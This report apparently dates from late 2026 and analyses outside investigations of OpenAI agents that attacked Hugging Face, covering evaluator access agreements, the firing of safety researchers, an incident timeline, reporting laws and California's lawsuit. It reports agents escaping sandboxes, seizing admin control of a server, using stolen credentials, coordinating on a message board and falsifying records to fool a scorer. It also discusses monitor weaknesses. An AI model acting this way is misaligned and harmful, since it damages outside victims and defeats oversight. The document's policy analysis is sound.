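Critics of the August inquiry argued that nobody in another industry would call it independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed the questions, supplied the data and the analysis tool, and held the right to redact. If it disliked the result, it could choose not to invite METR back. Some critics wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and does not need an airline's permission.

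People inside OpenAI also disagreed about how much METR should see, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

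The critics' objection to the investigation's limited scope is more convincing than their objection to OpenAI's right to redact the report. The report was unflattering despite that right, and described hundreds of agents knowingly attacking another company and trying to falsify their own records. But the investigation excluded most of the topics that bear on OpenAI's own responsibility, including training, safeguards, any wider pattern of incidents and the company's planned fixes.

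These limits affected what the investigators could explain. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many agents took orders from strangers on the message board, but the investigators could not pursue it because it was about training. Whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern has also become a more pressing question since August. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August inquiry could neither support nor refute that allegation.

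METR's main defence is that OpenAI gave access voluntarily and became more generous as the work went on. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in the data. Wijk and colleagues also think it was valuable to bring outsiders in early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A company that expects to lose control of an inquiry might not let investigators in until its lawyers have finished, or at all.

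METR's investigators also write that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. This influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, they write, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR had faced a similar problem in the spring, and writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on that report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that any company could have left the process silently, and said there that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

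METR was candid in saying that a harsher report would have made the next invitation less likely, and it is probably right. But readers can't tell which of its judgement calls this affected, so they should be careful about being reassured by mild wording or by a comparison that METR chose not to make. Better publication rights would only partly solve this, because an evaluator that fears losing access may not use them. The problem would be much smaller if laboratories had to admit investigators after serious incidents.

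METR's defence justifies accepting the August terms, since the alternative may have been no outside inquiry, but it does not make the result independent on questions the investigators were not allowed to ask. Wijk and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they list the exclusions plainly.

### Why laboratories want limits

Laboratories mostly justify these limits by pointing to trade secrets. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could leak valuable information. A few evaluators work with several competing laboratories, so an evaluator's employee might see one company's methods and later work on a rival's models. Even if the documents stay on company computers, the employee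 can still remember those methods.

Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. Anthropic does not show METR the architecture, or internal design, of its models because it considers the risk of a leak too high. But architecture can affect whether investigators will be able to read a model's reasoning. According to Hindustan Times, employees at AI companies spent the summer discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. An evaluator who cannot examine the architecture would have to infer such a change from the model's behavior. The evaluator might notice that the reasoning had become less informative, but this would be a poor way to learn what the company planned to build next.

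Laboratories also have reason to worry about evaluators' security, and METR's own record supports this concern. METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity, with output from private models and hidden chains of thought at the third level and information about architecture, training, release dates and internal incidents at the fourth. In February METR (2026) described its protections, which included physical login keys, approved devices, and controls that limited researchers to the transcripts they were authorised to see.

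Three months later, some third-level data was in a database where it didn't belong. The database was behind METR's public website for viewing transcripts and was supposed to contain only output from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive output as well. A bug in the site made it possible to query unpublished data. The attackers who targeted METR in May probed the site, though METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR took the site's query tool offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported it, and METR paid a bounty.

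METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a security lead. Before publishing its account of these events, it showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. This was probably sensible because the companies had an interest in the data, but it also shows how closely METR works with the companies it evaluates.

The near miss in May is a good reason for laboratories to control where their data is stored, which they can do by making evaluators work on company hardware, as Anthropic does with METR. It is a weaker reason to withhold information from evaluators who work that way, and it is irrelevant to whether evaluators should be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. There is no evidence that anyone reached the fourth-level information that laboratories guard most closely.

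OpenAI's remaining argument is that no standards exist for embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside a laboratory and use some of its internal resources. A spokesperson said this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and added that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. The field has not settled on a standard, but OpenAI had a detailed proposal to work from.

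### What evaluators asked for in September

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising to bring independent evaluators into the company. He said they would have "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such promises should mean. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets out five conditions:

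1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact reports only within a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
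4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions should be for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The conditions let a company keep its intellectual property out of a published report but not withhold it from the evaluator. This is the letter's most direct conflict with the laboratories' position.

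The letter's signatories are not neutral. They include the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that later reached an agreement with OpenAI, and a member of METR's policy staff, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators benefit from broader access and laboratories from narrower access, so the letter is best read as a serious proposal from one side. It refers to AEF-1, an existing set of standard terms, and cites METR's spring risk report as an early case of their adoption.

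### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's September agreement with METR on the four Claude intrusions went further than OpenAI's August terms. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for a wider pattern. Anthropic also lets its employees share confidential information with METR. Both sides must agree to any extension, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

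In October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted content.

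METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic appears to have come from this arrangement. The right to object matters there because a company may not want competitors to see the details that show how fast it is moving. Objecting can't restore the missing evidence, but it lets METR warn readers that a conclusion looks weaker or stronger in the published version than it did to METR.

Anthropic does not give every outside evaluator these terms. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider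 giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators learn little from access to staff if employees are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the August inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

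According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It had started looking for a leak after the news site The Information published a story on September 1 about the design of its Astra model. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the August inquiry. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that the use of the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

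The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

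Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company did not object to the access itself, so its reason for dismissing her is unclear.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have legal reasons for this, though he is sceptical of it because of its record. The two sides may also both have been sincere, with OpenAI believing that secrets were leaving through an unapproved channel and the researchers believing that they were doing their jobs. Too little evidence is public for outsiders to determine who is right.

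Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make future investigations harder. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but an employee who sees a METR contact dismissed, and does not know which conversations caused it, has good reason to say less to the next investigator.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, three fired employees urged the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with these evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

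### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each would work on a different part of alignment or safeguards. OpenAI would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

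Apollo's terms give the most detail about contact with staff. A team of six will work with OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

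OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The arrangement gives employees a clearer rule than they seem to have had before the dismissals, but an employee whom OpenAI hasn't already approved can't take a complaint to Apollo in confidence.

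Apollo also needs OpenAI to formally confirm, or attest to, information based on what employees say before publishing it, unless Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo can't establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. The terms do allow Apollo to report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

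There is a reasonable case for attestation, since employees can be wrong and a formal answer from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. But asking for one reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and if only a few people knew about the monitor, the company may be able to guess who talked. Apollo's right to report a refusal discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason, but it does less to protect an engineer who worries about being identified.

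OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can check.

METR's new terms at OpenAI are much better than the August terms in one respect. OpenAI has chosen its largest reinforcement learning run so far for METR to examine, and METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. Access to the models could let METR use methods like those that led Anthropic to revise its explanation of the Claude intrusions. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the company's monitoring again.

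Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of them.

### How the agreements compare

| Evaluator and laboratory | Scope | Access to data, models and staff | Control over publication |
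|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Data on request; no access to the main model; interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the report notes important omissions |
| METR at Anthropic, September | Four incidents, over eight weeks or longer | Transcripts from beyond the incident period; staff may share confidential information | Anthropic says it cannot veto findings on incidents |
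| METR at Anthropic, October onwards | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to internal risk teams, except for architecture, customer data and privileged information | No prior approval; METR can publicly question redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Four claims about covert subversion | Selected models and data; approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and must attest to some staff information |
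| METR at OpenAI, November | One large training run; METR sets priorities within it | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Internal resources that the assessment needs | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal computations | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some |

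None of these arrangements fully meets the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest on access, but the letter makes no exception for model architecture. The August inquiry is furthest from meeting them, because OpenAI limited the investigators to the data they were given and could redact anything not already public. Apollo's list of approved staff and the need to involve OpenAI when other employees make contact both conflict with the condition on private conversations.

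OpenAI brings in a wider range of expertise than Anthropic, because its four assessors will examine different problems, while at Anthropic METR alone has the highest level of access. But the independence of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four, is doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but he thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can't rely on it as an outside check the way it can rely on an assessment written mainly for publication.

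The condition on retaliation is the hardest to check. A contract can rule out lawsuits, and donations can protect an evaluator's income, but a laboratory can still punish an evaluator by not renewing the evaluator's access. To outsiders, this may look like an ordinary change of plan. METR's worry about future invitations shows that the possibility of losing access can influence a report even when nobody makes a threat.

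OpenAI's November agreements also fall short of Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI reportedly missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Transcripts can show that a model broke out of its sandbox in June, but an investigator would need internal messages or candid interviews to find out who noticed and why nobody acted.

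Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to back away from it quietly. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but says they do not meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention the earlier promise.

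His assessment seems right. The November agreements let outsiders study models and training in ways that OpenAI did not allow in August, but they cover particular assessments that OpenAI agreed to in advance. If its agents attacked another company, investigators would presumably have to negotiate a new scope, and OpenAI would again choose whom to invite.

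## How findings reach laboratories, victims, governments and the public

Before a laboratory can invite outside investigators, it has to know it has had an incident. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after the attack began, although parts of the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Hugging Face had stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it.

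### From the first file to the August reports

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) starts its chronology on April 20, when an agent wrote an arbitrary file to the company's internal software server. On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. On May 26 agents got onto the internet through the server. That day other agents, using a different route, found six publicly exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. At about the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

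A monitoring tool raised a security alert on June 27. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the server down, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. Responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

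Hugging Face detected the July attack with its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described a weekend intrusion by autonomous agents and said the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face was able to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it could not tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download.

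After learning of the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. The technical report dates this to July 17, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates it to July 16. On July 19 another alert led responders to agents that had broken into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. The next day the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and had found the address of OpenAI's software server during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only when they shared it.

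OpenAI told the public on July 21. The intervals below are calculated from these dates.

| Interval | Length | Who was uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| First file (April 20) to the internal team's observation (May 26) | 36 days | Apparently everyone at OpenAI |
| First security alert (June 27) to the start of the attack (July 11) | 14 days | Hugging Face; OpenAI's incident-response leaders, about the message board |
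| Start of the attack to Hugging Face's disclosure (July 16) | 5 days | The public; OpenAI; Hugging Face itself at first |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's recognition of its agents (July 20) | 4 days | Everyone, about whose agents they were |
| OpenAI's recognition to its public statement (July 21) | 1 day | The public |
| OpenAI's statement to the two full reports (August 26) | 36 days | The public, about how the agents had coordinated and why |

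Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* takes its figure of roughly ten days from a Wall Street Journal report. The figure is about right counting from the start of the attack on Hugging Face, but the headline could suggest that OpenAI had known all along. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, since the METR and Redwood investigation did not include checking OpenAI's report.

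If the account is accurate, the most harmful delay came before the attack. Responders could have asked on June 27, and again on July 5, why agents were organising on a server meant for installing software. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such cases. It does not explain what the on-call staff knew on June 27 or who agreed with their advice.

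Hugging Face may have lost time too. It says in its disclosure that it has changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

### What victims were told

Hugging Face was easy to notify because it already knew that someone had attacked it, but other victims may not have known. On July 28, a week after its first statement, OpenAI added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would keep notifying the owners of the services directly. But an account the agents used often belongs to someone else, who may have to rely on the service to pass on the warning.

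The public learned about one of these cases partly through a leak. The agents had broken into a customer's system on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief confirmed this to Axios' *Scoop* and said that Modal's own platform had not been compromised, because the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. An unnamed source added that the system was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. On July 30 Hugging Face corrected its own account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set up the system and labelled it CyberGym, and ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment. Readers of the earlier reports could easily have concluded that the benchmark's makers had left their own system exposed.

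OpenAI's technical report names Modal but refers to another affected service only as "Organization 1". Agents had used an account there to store stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI found no sign of damage to the service beyond the use of that account, so it is fair to spare the company bad publicity. But the service's other users cannot tell from the report whether they should check their own accounts.

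A useful notice to a victim can be short. It has to identify the accounts, credentials and times involved, but it doesn't have to explain the agents' motives. Hugging Face's first disclosure was a good example. The company listed what it knew the attacker had reached, said it was still checking for effects on customers, and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI went further in its first statement, claiming that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution to ExploitGym, but the outside investigation later pointed to a different main motive.

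Victims may also need help investigating. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, so the stolen credentials also stayed in-house. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders fuller access to its models' hacking abilities. This was useful, but it came after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

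Governments can be victims as well as regulators. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman said in November that the company had notified affected organisations. Judging whether those notices were prompt would require knowing when OpenAI found the access to each organisation's data and when it sent the warning. A health agency that is notified late has less time to fix the vulnerability and warn patients.

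### From conversations to a public report

Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24, other AI executives were publicly demanding more detail. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident the day before. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the victim's long technical account with the short update OpenAI had published by then.

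OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood on July 29, eight days after its first statement, and the investigators published 28 days later. In between, they shared findings with OpenAI in conversations and drafts. Conversation was fast, and it gave the investigators facts that were not in any transcript, such as how OpenAI had selected the data. It was also the hardest channel for outsiders to check, because readers see only what the investigators wrote down and OpenAI allowed them to publish.

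OpenAI's researchers helped the investigators understand the data, and OpenAI says the investigators' work informed its own analysis. This exchange probably improved both reports, but it also makes any agreement between them weaker confirmation than if the teams had worked separately.

The investigators gave OpenAI a first draft on August 1, 25 days before the public saw their findings. Not all of that delay was due to secrecy, because the investigators were still making important discoveries during their last visit, on August 15 and 16. They submitted a draft based on the fuller data on August 19. OpenAI returned comments and redactions the next night, the investigators sent a new version on August 21, and OpenAI sent its last changes on August 24. Obtaining adequate data took more than two weeks, and redaction and final editing took about one more.

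On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had read several drafts of the outside report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's before publication, so they could not point out errors or omissions beforehand. OpenAI's report covers the earlier alerts, the damage to its own systems and its planned repairs. The outside report gives much more detail on what the agents thought and how they worked together. Neither report explains why OpenAI let the June run continue.

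Readers can also check less in the public version of the outside report, because it paraphrases some of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues put the paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure what an agent had meant. The marking is honest, but readers still have to accept the investigators' interpretation. This matters most for questions of motive, where the original wording was often ambiguous.

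Publishing whole transcripts, as Anthropic did for the PyPI incident, lets readers interpret the evidence themselves. This would be much harder for the Hugging Face attack because the investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These presumably contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. Even the complete set would mislead readers who had no other information, because the agents constantly wrote about a scorer that would check their transcripts, and only OpenAI's staff could explain that no such check existed.

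### The pilot review at OpenAI

Another report METR and Redwood produced that summer remains mostly private. From July 21 to August 11, they ran a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA reports that each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

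OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on October 22, which was 72 days after the review ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than a summary and had let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it.

Keeping this kind of report private makes sense because a detailed description of a monitor's weaknesses would help people evade it, and agents with internet access might find the description too. A private report can also give engineers the details they need to repair the system, without waiting for anyone to agree on public wording.

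OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public has only OpenAI's word for them. The claim may seem better supported than it is because it appeared alongside the evaluators' findings. It also covers only production safeguards, the protections on systems in regular use. OpenAI had switched many of these off for testing when the Hugging Face attack happened.

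The summary was also somewhat out of date when it appeared on October 22. The evaluators had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the review.

The evaluators could solve most of this with a short follow-up that exposes nothing sensitive. They could test each repair and publish how many worked, how many failed and when they ran the test. METR may be able to do this, since OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let it test the monitoring system again.

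### What the law requires

OpenAI's public reports and the pilot summary were voluntary. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to a government.

| | California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
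| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2, 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception of the developer by a model | A definition close to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or breach of fundamental-rights law |
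| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
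| Is the report public? | No; the state publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No; the office reports annually | No general duty to publish it |
| Must the developer admit an outside investigator? | No | No | Not automatically; the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |

The triggers fit the Hugging Face attack poorly. Nobody was killed or physically injured, so the most likely trigger in California would be deception. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer is the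 first to judge whether the incident meets the trigger.

The European code is a better match because it has a specific deadline for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not cover a research model it never put on the market. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was on the market. Cases with no measurable harm, such as the German wiki posts, may fall outside all three laws.

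Shorter deadlines would not have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on July 20 and made a public statement on July 21. Counted from July 20, New York's 72-hour limit would have ended on July 23, the European code's five-day limit on July 25, and California's 15-day limit on August 4. If the deadlines had run from July 5, when responders found the administrator-level break-in, the European limit would have expired on July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. But on July 5 the known damage was confined to OpenAI's own server, and the company could reasonably have said that no reportable incident had occurred.

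A reporting law is of limited use when a laboratory sees its agents misbehave but doesn't recognise that it is serious. It would help to require reports of specific behaviour, such as an agent gaining administrator access without permission, even if no one has yet been harmed. Developers would rightly complain that this would produce many trivial reports. A regulator could deal with that by accepting brief monthly logs of minor cases and asking for prompt, detailed reports only when an agent reaches an outside system or disables a control.

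Mandatory reports have an advantage over voluntary disclosure because a single office receives them from several companies. If each laboratory affected by the Irregular exercises had sent in a report, an official could have noticed the common supplier before the companies announced their cases separately. An anonymised annual summary would come too late, so the office would have to compare reports as they arrived and warn other laboratories.

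None of these laws gives METR or any similar organisation a right to enter a laboratory after an incident. EU law comes closest, because it lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. However, the Commission does not have to use this power, and evaluating a model is narrower than investigating what the company's managers knew.

### What California can compel

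Hugging Face had brought in law enforcement by July 16, before anyone knew the attacker was OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on July 21 that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and later that month served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. On November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's first statement, he sued the company in San Francisco. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It does not depend on the incident-reporting law. The state wants the court to stop the alleged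 conduct and award damages.

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If so, a state with legal powers learned the scale of the problem before the public did.

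It is not clear what the 80 incidents are. The attorney general's office refers both to losing control of agents at least 80 times and to at least 80 "cyber incidents", which may not be the same thing. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and did nothing else might count as a loss of control but not as a cyber incident. In July OpenAI wrote that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. This could fit with 80 losses of control if most of them never involved an outsider, or if OpenAI found many of them later. Without a list and a definition, the number cannot be compared with METR's 44 incidents or the 19 actions that AISI reported. No court has tested any of the allegations.

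The subpoena seems to have produced a total but few details. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, would keep cooperating with the attorney general, and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

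A lawsuit gives the state more ways to get evidence. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. California could ask for internal messages from June 27 and July 5 and question the staff who let the run continue. It could presumably also seek the unredacted METR and Redwood report. An employee who was afraid to talk to METR after the October dismissals might speak more freely if a court ordered them to answer.

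Forcing disclosure through the courts has drawbacks. Lawyers prepare the witnesses, and both sides look for evidence about liability, which may not best explain why the agents acted as they did. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public record, and a settlement could end the case before much comes out. Discovery can also take years, whereas Wijk and colleagues published within a month, with help from researchers who were trying to understand the same events.

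The suit could also discourage voluntary disclosure. According to KPBS, California based its allegations partly on OpenAI's own reports, so other laboratories may decide to publish less. This effect will be weaker if companies expect to have to give the state their underlying records anyway. A company would then gain little by leaving an incident out of a public report, and it might face a further claim for misleading the public.

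## How fixes spread from one organisation to another

Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. The search is the clearest example from that summer of one laboratory acting on another's incident.

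Showing that a fix has spread is harder. By the end of August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had all announced closer monitoring of their tests and tighter control over what agents could reach. Each of the four had been involved in an incident of its own, and might have made these changes without hearing about the others' incidents. They may also have learned from one another; OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the lessons of the attack extend to all AI companies.

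Here, diffusion means that one organisation adopts a mitigation because of what it learned from another's incident. A mitigation is a change meant to make incidents less likely or less harmful. Most of the difficulty in identifying diffusion is in showing that the organisation adopted the mitigation because of that incident and not for some other reason.

### How two laboratories can end up with the same fix

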